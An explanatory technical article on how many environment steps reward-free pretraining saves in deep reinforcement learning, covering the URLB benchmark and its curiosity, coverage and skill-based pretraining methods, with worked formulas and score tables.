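# How many environment steps reward-free pretraining saves in reinforcement learning

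## Two-phase training and what counts as a saved step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the task's designer decides how to compute it. For a simulated robot learning to run, the reward might be its forward speed. Agents usually start with randomly initialized neural networks and learn a single task. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes this training from scratch as a standard approach in the field and connects it with the large amounts of data that agents need.

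Reward-free pretraining, also called unsupervised reinforcement learning, adds a phase before the agent trains on the task reward. In this first phase, the agent spends a long time in the environment without a task, guided by a signal it computes itself. If it learns something useful, such as how to keep its balance or how its limbs respond to force, the second phase should be shorter. How much shorter depends on the pretraining method, the learning algorithm, the domain and, to a surprising degree, how one counts steps.

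Two-phase training is attractive because one pretrained agent can then be trained on many rewards. Designers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, as Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, and rerunning the whole learning algorithm after every revision wastes data. A pretrained agent would need only the second phase to learn a corrected reward.

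### How the agent learns

At each moment $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. This exchange is one environment step. Researchers call it learning from states when the observation is a list of joint angles and velocities, and learning from pixels when it is a camera image. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions.

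A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Much of the evidence on pretraining comes from agents that learn with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced this algorithm for continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. DDPG trains two networks, an actor $\pi_\theta$ and a critic $Q_\phi$, with weights $\theta$ and $\phi$. The actor takes an observation and outputs an action. The critic takes an observation and an action and estimates the return from taking that action and following the actor afterwards. The agent stores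 every step in a replay buffer, $\mathcal{D}$, and both networks learn from small random batches of stored steps.

The critic's weights change so as to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t,r_t,o_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\phi(o_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma\, Q_{\bar\phi}(o_{t+1},\pi_\theta(o_{t+1}))\big)^2\Big]$$

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose the critic rates an action at 10, the action earns a reward of 1, and the critic rates the next situation at 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first estimate should have been $1 + 0.99 \times 12 = 12.88$, so the update raises it. The bar in $Q_{\bar\phi}$ marks a second copy of the critic whose weights slowly follow those of the first. Without this copy, the target would shift with every update, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning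 was then very poor in many environments.

The actor's loss is shorter:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{o_t\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\phi(o_t,\pi_\theta(o_t))\big]$$

Reducing it means shifting the actor's output towards actions the critic rates more highly. During training, the agent adds random noise to the actor's choice because the agent would otherwise rarely try new actions.

The task enters these two formulas only through the term $r_t$. Pretraining replaces $r_t$ with a number the agent can compute without knowing any task, and the same code then trains an actor to maximize that number. DDPG is also off-policy, meaning that its critic can learn from steps that an older or quite different policy generated, so experience from one phase of training can, at least in principle, be used in another.

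The usual choice for learning from pixels is DrQ-v2, which Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) built on DDPG in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*. DrQ-v2 adds an encoder, a network that compresses each stack of three images into a short vector for the actor and the critic. It also shifts the training images at random by up to four pixels so that the encoder does not rely on incidental details. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats DrQ-v2 as a strong baseline.

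### The two phases

*URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), is a set of twelve simulated control tasks with common code for eight pretraining methods. It turned pretraining into a fixed procedure, which runs as follows.

1. The actor, the critic and the encoder start with random weights, and the replay buffer starts empty.
2. At each pretraining step the agent takes the actor's action plus some noise and receives the next observation. No task reward arrives.
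3. The agent stores the observation, the action and the next observation in the buffer.
4. It draws a batch from the buffer, computes an intrinsic reward for each stored step (for example, how badly a learned model predicted what came next) and updates its networks with the two losses above, using the intrinsic reward as $r_t$.
5. After the last pretraining step it saves the weights of all the networks.
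6. For each task, a new agent loads the saved weights and begins with an empty buffer.
7. At each fine-tuning step this agent acts as before, but the environment now returns the task reward as well. The agent stores it with the rest of the step and updates its networks with the same two losses.
8. When the budget of fine-tuning steps runs out, the experimenters measure the agent's score on the task. The next task starts again from the weights saved in line 5, so nothing learned on one task reaches another.

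In URLB, the first phase lasts up to 2 million steps, with snapshots saved after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million. The second lasts 100,000 steps. In *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*, Laskin and Yarats (2022) describe this design as a long unsupervised phase followed by a short supervised one. They contrast it with training a separate agent on every task, where each agent could need billions of steps if the tasks were as hard as Go.

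URLB carries only the network weights from the first phase to the second. It leaves behind the recorded experience, although the buffer holds up to a million steps that an off-policy learner could reuse with the new reward filled in. Jin and colleagues study the opposite arrangement, in which the agent keeps its data from the reward-free phase and must find a good policy for any reward from that data alone. A URLB agent has to collect fresh experience for every task, so any steps it saves must come from what its networks learned in the first phase.

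The pretrained networks are not equally useful for fine-tuning. The actor has learned a repertoire of movements. With pixels, the encoder has learned to process images, while with states there is by default effectively no encoder, because the observations go straight into the other networks. The critic, however, has learned to predict future intrinsic reward, such as future surprise, and a task such as walking forwards requires a different prediction. URLB copies the critic anyway, so some of the fine-tuning steps must go into correcting it.

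### Two measures of saving

There are two common ways to measure a pretrained agent's advantage over an agent trained from scratch on the same task. The fixed-budget score, which URLB reports, is the performance an agent reaches after a set number of steps with the task reward, usually 100,000. Steps to target is the number of steps with the task reward that each agent needs to reach a set level of performance. Only steps to target directly measures how many steps pretraining saves.

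*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys how experience with one task can speed up learning another. It lists five measures, including steps to target, which it calls "time to threshold". Taylor and Stone warn that a method's apparent benefit will depend on the exact threshold. They also separate studies that count the learner's earlier training from those that don't. Both measures, as defined here, leave out the pretraining steps.

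An invented example makes the difference plain. Imagine a task scored from 0 to 100 and two agents whose learning curves pass through these points:

| Target score | Steps needed from scratch | Steps needed after pretraining | Steps saved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5 |
| 60 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 1 |

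At 100,000 steps the pretrained agent scores 60 and the other scores 30. The saving in training steps depends on the target score, so doubling the score at this point doesn't mean that pretraining halves the training time. The pretrained agent needs one fifth as many steps to reach 30, but pretraining saves no steps in reaching 90. The saving is largest at 30 when measured as a ratio, but largest at 60 when measured as a number of steps.

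The two scores at 100,000 steps are also not enough to reconstruct the rest of the table. The saving for a target of 60 depends on when the agent trained from scratch reaches that score, which happens after the experiment ends, if at all. If the scratch agent improves abruptly and reaches 60 after 120,000 steps, pretraining has saved only 20,000 steps. If it gets stuck at 55 for good, no finite number describes the saving. In both cases, the scores at 100,000 steps are 60 with pretraining and 30 without. These scores do show that pretraining helped at that budget, which is useful to know if the budget is a real limit, for example because a robot wears out.

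One likely reason benchmarks prefer a fixed budget is that short runs take less compute, and URLB already required roughly 8,000 of them. Another is that a fixed-budget score always exists, whereas an agent may never reach a given target. Taylor and Stone mention a compromise: choose a range of thresholds and plot the time needed to reach each. This produces a curve, though most readers would like a single number.

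### Frames, normalised scores and seeds

Papers count steps differently. A simulator advances in small increments called frames, and agents often repeat each action for several frames before choosing another. In URLB, each action lasts two frames when agents learn from pixels and one frame when they learn from states. Its settings tables give budgets in frames, so a fine-tuning budget of 100,000 allows 100,000 decisions for an agent that learns from states but only 50,000 for one that learns from pixels.

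Yarats and colleagues use "environment steps" for frames and "actor steps" for the agent's decisions, so their environment step is half of an exchange between agent and environment. The URLB software logs the two counts separately. Ecosyste.ms' *The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB)*, a copy of the instructions that come with the code, includes a sample log entry with 6,000 frames, 3,000 agent steps and 6 episodes, or attempts at the task, of 1,000 frames each. If both agents in a comparison repeat their actions equally often, the repetition does not affect the saving expressed as a factor, but it does affect the number of steps saved. It can also distort a comparison between papers by a factor of two or more. Lillicrap and colleagues, for instance, held each action for three frames.

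Scores also need a common scale, because a return of 400 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. URLB divides each score by the score of a reference agent trained from scratch on the same task for 2 million steps. The reference agent is DDPG for states and DrQ-v2 for pixels. An agent that earns 450 where the reference earns 900 has a normalised score of 50%. Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved if agents came close to 100% within the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning.

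A normalised score measures performance, not training time, so 50% does not mean half the training. Even a score of 100% would leave the saving uncertain. If a pretrained agent needed its full 100,000 steps to match a reference trained for 2 million, the saving could be as high as a factor of 20. But if the reference had stopped improving after 300,000 steps, the factor would be 3. Lillicrap and colleagues use a different normalisation, with 0 as the score of random actions and 1 as the score of a planning program with full knowledge of the simulated physics, so their 0.5 does not mean the same as URLB's 50%.

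Results also depend on chance. Each training run uses a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the exploration noise, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce very different results. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained agents on a car-racing game, some agents learned to complete a lap and others failed to learn any sensible policy. URLB uses ten seeds for each result and reports the mean with its standard error. For an agent trained from scratch on state inputs to make a four-legged robot stand, the result is 392 ± 73. With ten runs, a standard error of 73 implies a standard deviation of about 230 points between runs, so a difference of 50 points between two methods on that task would be weak evidence that one is better.

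Steps to target is hard to average across random seeds. If three out of ten runs never reach the target, the mean is undefined, and researchers have to use another measure, such as the median run's step count or the step at which the averaged learning curve crosses the target. These measures can give different answers for the same ten runs.

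## Three families of pretraining objective: curiosity, coverage and skills

The eight pretraining methods in URLB differ only in the intrinsic reward that replaces $r_t$ during the first phase. Laskin and colleagues sort them into three families. Curiosity methods reward the agent for reaching situations that a learned model predicts badly. Coverage methods reward it for reaching situations unlike those already in its buffer. Skill methods give the actor an extra input, the skill vector, and reward the agent when different skill vectors lead to recognizably different behaviour.

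In the formulas below, $z_t$ is the encoded observation, which for an agent that learns from states is usually the observation itself.

### Curiosity

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which pays the agent for its own prediction errors:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert f(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

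Here $f$ is a forward model, a network that predicts the next encoded observation, and $\eta$ scales the reward. The computation has four steps.

1. The encoder turns two successive observations into $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$.
2. An inverse model looks at both and predicts which action led from one to the other. Its errors train the encoder.
3. The forward model takes $z_t$ and the action and predicts $z_{t+1}$.
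4. The squared distance between prediction and outcome becomes the reward. It also serves as the forward model's loss, so the reward for a familiar event shrinks with practice.

If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the outcome is (0.5, 0.9), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

The inverse model filters out distractions. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict each leaf's position, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep watching the tree indefinitely. An encoder that only has to capture enough to identify the agent's own action doesn't need to represent the leaves. However, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that such features may also omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. URLB's experiments on states don't use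 this filter, because the forward model there predicts the next joint angles and velocities directly.

**The noisy-TV problem.** If a maze contains a television that shows random static, an agent that maximizes prediction error will stop in front of it. When a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains. The error for a corridor that the model has learned is near zero, so the television gives the agent more reward. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a reward in 1991.

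Prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and disappears as the agent collects more, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and never disappears. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on by pressing a button. ICM can ignore the television that is always on, since static carries no information about the agent's action. But when pressing the button changes the picture, the picture helps to identify the action, so the encoder has to represent the picture even though the forward model cannot predict it. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a simulated 3D maze.

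**Disagreement.** Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the single forward model with an ensemble of five. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_i(z_t,a_t) - \bar f(z_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

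where $\bar f$ is the average prediction of the $N$ models. Take the random pixel again. Early in training the five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.08. After thousands of examples all five predict about 0.5, and the variance is close to zero. Each model's prediction error is still 0.25, but the models agree, so the agent has no reason to stay.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit between 2 and 9. Even after many samples, prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, while ensemble variance fell almost to zero for both. In a maze with a television whose channel the agent could change, Disagreement beat a reward based on prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well. The agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, so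 the maze experiment did not test pretraining alone.

The formula for Disagreement doesn't contain $z_{t+1}$, so an agent can compute the reward for an action before taking it. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses this property in Plan2Explore, which combines ensemble variance with Dreamer, a base learner that trains its actor inside a world model. The agent can then look for situations where its models' predictions differ without first encountering them by chance.

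**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave up predicting the future altogether. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $\hat g$ learns to reproduce the target's output for each observation the agent collects, and the reward is its error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat g(o_t) - g(o_t)\rVert^2$$

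Errors in predicting the target's output indicate novelty, even though the output has no meaning in itself, because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs similar to those they have trained on.

Researchers disagree about whether RND solves the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues argue that it does, because the target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor could learn it perfectly. Laskin and colleagues write in URLB that RND can still suffer from it. Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the kind of noise. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) found that in a small maze with randomly moving blocks, an RND agent explored everything, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the future got stuck. RND did suffer badly when noise corrupted the agent's observations. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) let an agent switch on a screen of white noise at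 any time and found that RND's reward was highest at the screen. White noise never repeats, so each image is new to the predictor even though its target is fixed.

The noise does not always hurt performance much. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent trained to reach a goal. Yet the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, and the other agent's by 8%.

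An older remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The ICM paper dismissed this in 2017 because nobody knew a practical way to compute it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a version it describes as tractable, in a grid of 900 cells, half of which produce random observations.

**What remains after pretraining.** A curiosity reward disappears as the agent learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's two serious drawbacks. If the predictor became perfect, every action would earn zero and the reward would no longer favour any behaviour. The incentive for particular behaviours fades long before then. Burda and colleagues trained an RND agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* without showing it the score. The agent learned to interact with objects that earned points, but had no incentive to continue once these interactions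 became repetitive. The final actor therefore reflects what was still hard to predict late in pretraining, rather than everything the agent once learned to do.

The forward model does keep much of this knowledge, because it has learned how the body responds to each action. But URLB fine-tunes only the actor, critic and encoder, so a DDPG agent does not use the forward model in the second phase.

### Coverage

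Coverage methods aim to spread the agent's visits evenly over everything it can reach. The usual measure of evenness is entropy. If an agent divides its time among $n$ places in proportions $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the entropy of its visits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy of the agent's state visits is zero when the agent stays in one state and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when it spends equal time in all $n$ states. Liu and Abbeel (2021) explain in *Behavior From the Void* that they maximize this entropy because a general exploration strategy has to visit, with high probability, any state that a later task might reward.

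Estimating the probability of each state is hard when the states are continuous, like a robot's joint angles, and even harder when they are camera images. Liu and Abbeel's method, Active Pre-Training (APT), measures distances instead. An encoded observation that lies far from its nearest neighbours must be in a sparsely visited region. In URLB the agent computes the reward as follows.

1. It draws a random batch of stored steps and encodes the observations.
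2. For each encoded observation $z$, it finds the $k$ nearest others in the batch, $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(k)}$. URLB sets $k$ to 12.
3. It averages the distances, adds 1 and takes the logarithm:

$$r = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert z - z^{(j)}\rVert\Big)$$

Liu and Abbeel's own formula raises each distance to the power of the number of dimensions, so the two formulas are identical in one dimension. For example, suppose the batch contains four observations at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and let $k=1$.

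| Position | Nearest neighbour | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2.20 |

The reward for the isolated observation is about three times as large as each of the others, so the actor learns to return to that region. Once the agent returns and stores an observation at 9, the reward at 10 falls to 0.69, the same as the others. The sum of the rewards acts as a rough estimate of entropy. It is 4.28 for the positions in the table, but would be 5.87 if the four observations were evenly spaced between 0 and 10.

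One weakness of APT is that it compares each observation with only a small random batch from the buffer, which may hold a million steps. In the example, suppose the buffer already contains an observation at 9. The reward at 10 is 0.69 if the batch includes that observation and 2.20 if it doesn't. The same observation can therefore receive very different rewards from one update to the next, particularly in regions the agent has only recently discovered.

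ProtoRL, from Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations*, reduces this randomness. It learns 512 prototypes, points that spread out over the encoded observations and divide them into clusters. The encoder and prototypes train together on a prediction task: given one observation, predict the cluster of the next. A balancing step assigns equally many observations in each batch to every prototype, so the prototypes cannot all crowd into the busiest region. The agent then selects four candidates for each prototype and stores them in a queue. It measures nearest-neighbour distances to this queue instead of to a random batch:

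$$r = \lVert z - z^{(k)}_{\text{queue}}\rVert$$

The queue represents rare regions as well as common ones, so it would almost always contain an observation near the one at 9. URLB's version of the reward sums the logarithms of the distances to several neighbours.

When pretraining ends, a coverage agent has an actor that seeks out rarely visited regions and, if the agent learns from pixels, an encoder trained on a wide range of images. Yarats and colleagues built their method around the encoder. They froze it and the prototypes before the second phase, then added a small coverage reward to the task reward, so the prototypes continued to guide exploration. URLB drops the coverage reward in the second phase.

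The main failure of coverage methods is that the final actor may explore poorly. Many of these methods maximize the entropy of all the states visited during training, and Xie and colleagues note that this does not require the final policy to explore well. An agent might spend its first million steps in the left half of a maze and its second million in the right half. Its replay buffer would cover the whole maze, but its actor would go right. This is a problem in URLB, which keeps the actor and discards the buffer.

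Coverage also depends on how the agent measures distance between observations. Two images of static are far apart pixel by pixel, so without a good encoder, an agent that seeks coverage is also drawn to a television showing static. Even without noise, a robot with many joints can produce widely spaced observations by thrashing about, which may prepare it poorly for walking.

### Skills

A curiosity or coverage agent ends pretraining with a single policy. A skill agent ends with many, all stored in one actor. The actor receives the observation and a skill vector $w$, and changing $w$ changes the behaviour. The aim is to maximize the mutual information between encoded observations and skill vectors, which measures how much one reveals about the other. There are two ways to write it:

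$$I(z;w) = H(w) - H(w\mid z)$$

$$I(z;w) = H(z) - H(z\mid w)$$

In the version that begins with $H(w)$, the agent should use many different skills, and an observer who sees only the robot's state should have little doubt about which skill is active. In the version that begins with $H(z)$, the agent should visit many different states overall, but each skill should lead to a few predictable ones. The two expressions are always equal, but they lead to different algorithms because the agent has to estimate different quantities.

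DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", uses the version with $H(w)$. In URLB it works like this.

1. Every 50 steps the agent picks one of 16 skills at random.
2. The actor chooses actions based on the observation and the skill.
3. A second network, the discriminator $q$, estimates from the observation alone how likely each skill is.
4. The agent earns $\log q(w\mid z) - \log p(w)$, where $w$ is the true skill and $p(w)$ is its probability of selection, here 1/16.
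5. The discriminator trains on the true answer.

If the discriminator does no better than chance, the reward is $\log\tfrac{1}{16} - \log\tfrac{1}{16} = 0$. If it identifies the skill with certainty, the reward is $\log 16$, or about 2.77. The actor and the discriminator thus cooperate, as the actor learns skills that are easier to recognize and the discriminator gets better at recognizing them.

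Three other skill methods appear in the evidence on savings: State Marginal Matching (SMM), Active Pretraining with Successor Features (APS) and Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC). *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the last of these.

| Method | Intrinsic reward | Skill vector |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | $\log q(w\mid z) - \log p(w)$ | one of 16 skills |
| SMM | $\log p^*(z) - \log q_w(z) - \log p(w) + \log d(w\mid z)$ | one of 4 skills |
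| APS | $r^{\text{APT}}(z) + \log q(z\mid w)$ | 10 continuous numbers |
| CIC | nearest-neighbour reward for pairs of successive states | 64 continuous numbers |

SMM's last two terms repeat DIAYN's reward, with $d$ as the discriminator. The first two terms push each skill to spread out. $p^*$ describes how often the agent should visit each state, and $q_w$ estimates how often it visits that state under skill $w$. The agent earns a bonus in states it visits less often than it should.

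APS starts from $H(s)$, the entropy of the states the agent visits. It takes APT's reward for overall variety and adds a term that is high when the state is typical of the current skill. It estimates that term with successor features, which predict the features the agent will encounter if it keeps following a given skill.

CIC replaces the discriminator with a matching task. One network encodes a transition $\tau$, meaning a state and the state that follows it, and another encodes the skill vector. Their similarity is

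$$f(\tau,w) = \frac{g_1(\tau)^\top g_2(w)}{\lVert g_1(\tau)\rVert\,\lVert g_2(w)\rVert\,T}$$

with a constant $T$ that controls how sharply the score separates good matches from bad ones. For each skill in a batch of $N$, the networks learn to give the transition that really came from it a higher score than the others. They do this by maximizing

$$f(\tau_i,w_i) - \log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f(\tau_j,w_i)$$

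Laskin and colleagues compared several rewards for CIC and chose the simplest, which applies APT's nearest-neighbour formula to the encoded transitions. The matching task and its skills affect this reward only by shaping the encoding in which the agent measures distance. The researchers describe CIC as effectively an APT agent with a skill vector and a contrastive discriminator. Both the matching task and the entropy reward seem necessary, since the policy on the four-legged robot collapsed when either was removed. CIC therefore belongs to the coverage family as much as to the skill family, and its results cannot show that recognizable skills alone are enough.

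### Why a few skills can be satisfied by poses

Laskin and colleagues illustrate the main failure of skill methods with a 10-by-10 grid and an agent with four skills. The agent can use each skill to move to a different neighbouring cell and stay there. The skill can then be inferred perfectly from the cell, and mutual information reaches its maximum, but the agent has visited only four of the hundred cells.

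The objective doesn't reward further exploration, because it gives the same value to an agent that barely moves and to one that explores the whole grid. If each of the four skills stays in its own cell, $H(z)=\log 4$ and $H(z\mid w)=0$, so the mutual information is $\log 4$. If each skill instead covers its own quarter of the 100-cell grid uniformly, $H(z)$ rises to $\log 100$ and $H(z\mid w)$ rises to $\log 25$, so the mutual information is still $\log 4$, which is the maximum for four skills.

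A walking robot can take the same shortcut. Its state includes every joint angle, so it can lie on the ground in 16 different poses, one for each skill, and a discriminator can tell them apart without error. Standing up would be difficult and would add nothing to the reward. Laskin and colleagues observed that the skills DIAYN learned for the two-legged and four-legged robots all ended in frozen poses, which earlier researchers had compared to yoga. Xie and colleagues note more generally that the smallest differences between states can be enough to maximize this objective.

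Starting from $H(z)$ does not remove the shortcut, because the total is the same. Laskin and colleagues concede that an agent trained this way may explore at first but still retreat to neighbouring cells once its discriminator is accurate. A larger skill space raises the maximum information. Sixteen skills allow at most 4 bits, while CIC's matching task, with batches of 1,024, can measure up to 10 bits. CIC's reward also leaves out the term that would favour keeping each skill in one place. With too many skills, such as a hundred, the agent could memorize the grid, one cell per skill, though Laskin and colleagues had not seen this happen in practice.

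### The Hopper experiment

DIAYN may be prone to frozen poses, but its inventors had earlier reported varied, dynamic skills, including for simulated robots that hop and run. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the simulator explained the difference. The early experiments used OpenAI Gym, where an episode ends as soon as the robot loses its balance. URLB uses the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot is lying down.

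Ending the episode early reveals part of the task, as Burda and colleagues had already warned in their large-scale study of curiosity. An agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive can score highly in the Atari game *Breakout* without seeing the score, because staying alive requires playing well. Burda and colleagues therefore hid the end of the episode from their agents.

Laskin and colleagues ran three agents on the hopper, a one-legged robot, in both the Gym and DeepMind Control simulators. One used DIAYN, one used ICM and one received a constant reward of 1 per step. None received the task reward, which the researchers recorded as a loose measure of how varied the behaviour was. In Gym, the DIAYN agent earned more task reward than the ICM agent, but the constant-reward agent earned the most by learning to stand and balance. In DeepMind Control, the ICM agent earned some task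 reward, while the other two earned almost none.

The constant reward contains no information about hopping, so whatever the agent learned from it in Gym must have come from the rule that ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls after 20 steps gets a return of about 18, and one that never falls gets 100. When episodes have a fixed length, every behaviour gets the same return. DIAYN benefits from the rule in a similar way. Its reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so longer episodes give a higher return.

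The experiment is good evidence that Gym results overstate what DIAYN learns without help, but weaker evidence in favour of ICM. The researchers scaled returns by the highest any agent reached, which was about 1,000 in Gym but only about 3 in DeepMind Control, where a perfect episode would earn close to 1,000. ICM did not learn to hop there either. The experiment also covers only one robot and compares two whole simulators. Switching off early termination within Gym would have isolated the cause more cleanly.

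### What each family predicts about savings

None of these rewards is based on a future task, so any saving in task-reward steps depends on how well the pretrained behaviour happens to fit the later task. The pattern of savings may therefore differ between the three families.

If curiosity mainly teaches the agent how its body and the world respond, pretraining should save more steps for a base learner that keeps its world model than for DDPG. More pretraining might even hurt DDPG, as the curiosity reward fades and the actor drifts towards whatever is still unpredictable. Disagreement should have little advantage over ICM on URLB, because the benchmark's simulated environments lack the random noise that would distract ICM.

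Coverage pretraining should save the most steps on tasks where the hard part is finding the reward, such as reaching a small target with a robotic arm. It should help less on tasks such as running, where reward is available from the start and the difficulty is coordination.

Skill methods should save the most steps when one of the learned skills comes close to solving the task, so that fine-tuning can begin by choosing a good skill vector. DIAYN's frozen poses might help a robot that has to stand but should do little for one that has to run. They could even add steps if the actor first has to unlearn lying still.

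## The standard benchmark: scores after 100,000 task steps

URLB can test these predictions because its eight methods use the same base learner, simulated robots and number of steps. Earlier comparisons lacked this control. Laskin and colleagues point out that the original ICM and APT agents used different learning algorithms. Even small differences between implementations of the same algorithm can change scores considerably, regardless of the pretraining.

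### Bodies, tasks and inputs

The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. Walker is a two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. It has to stand, walk, run and flip. Quadruped has four legs, moves in three dimensions and has to stand, walk, run and jump. Jaco is a robotic arm with a three-fingered gripper, and its tasks are to reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right. Laskin and colleagues rank Walker as the easiest body and Jaco as the hardest.

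Agents pretrain on a body without a task, so all four Walker tasks use the same pretraining. The twelve tasks are therefore not fully independent. If a pretrained Quadruped has learned how to get up, all four of its scores will probably be higher.

The benchmark tests each method with both states (joint angles and velocities) and pixels, which helps separate two possible benefits of pretraining. States describe the robot's situation almost perfectly, so an agent that learns from them has little to gain from pretraining except useful behaviour. An agent that learns from pixels must also learn to extract this information from images, and pretraining might help with that too.

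Laskin and colleagues judged pretrained agents by their score after 100,000 steps with the task reward, because this measure works for any agent and because they wanted agents that adapt quickly. They also considered measuring the variety of the data an agent collects, but they knew of no general way to do this. Another option was to test agents on new goals without fine-tuning, which only works for agents that take a goal as an input.

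Skill methods also have to choose a skill vector. According to the CIC paper by Laskin and colleagues, URLB's skill agents use the first 4,000 fine-tuning steps, or four episodes, to do this. They then train the actor and critic for the remaining 96,000 steps with that skill fixed.

### From task scores to a percentage

The CIC paper lists URLB's reference scores, which come from agents trained from scratch for 2 million steps. The table below compares them with the scores of two DDPG agents that learn from states. One was trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, and the other was pretrained with Disagreement for 2 million steps and then fine-tuned for 100,000.

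| Task | Reference | From scratch | Normalised | Disagreement | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Flip | 799 | 538 | 67% | 491 | 61% |
| Walker Run | 796 | 325 | 41% | 444 | 56% |
| Walker Stand | 984 | 899 | 91% | 907 | 92% |
| Walker Walk | 971 | 748 | 77% | 782 | 81% |
| Quadruped Jump | 888 | 236 | 27% | 668 | 75% |
| Quadruped Run | 888 | 157 | 18% | 461 | 52% |
| Quadruped Stand | 920 | 392 | 43% | 840 | 91% |
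| Quadruped Walk | 866 | 229 | 26% | 721 | 83% |
| Jaco bottom left | 193 | 72 | 37% | 134 | 69% |
| Jaco bottom right | 203 | 117 | 58% | 122 | 60% |
| Jaco top left | 191 | 116 | 61% | 117 | 61% |
| Jaco top right | 223 | 94 | 42% | 140 | 63% |

For Walker, the average for the agent trained from scratch is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{538}{799}+\frac{325}{796}+\frac{899}{984}+\frac{748}{971}\right) = 69.1\%$$

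The same calculation gives 28.3% for Quadruped and 49.5% for Jaco, and the average across the three bodies is 49.0%. An agent without pretraining therefore reaches about half the reference score in one twentieth of the steps, which leaves much less room for improvement than a starting score of zero would.

The Disagreement agent averages 72.5% on Walker, 75.4% on Quadruped and 63.4% on Jaco, or 70.4% overall. Overall, it scores 21 percentage points higher than an agent trained from scratch, and nearly three quarters of that difference comes from Quadruped. On Walker it scores only about 3 points higher.

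Normalisation gives small changes on Jaco a lot of weight because the reference return is only 193. Disagreement adds 62 points of return on the bottom-left target, which counts as 32 percentage points, while its 119-point gain on Walker Run counts as only 15.

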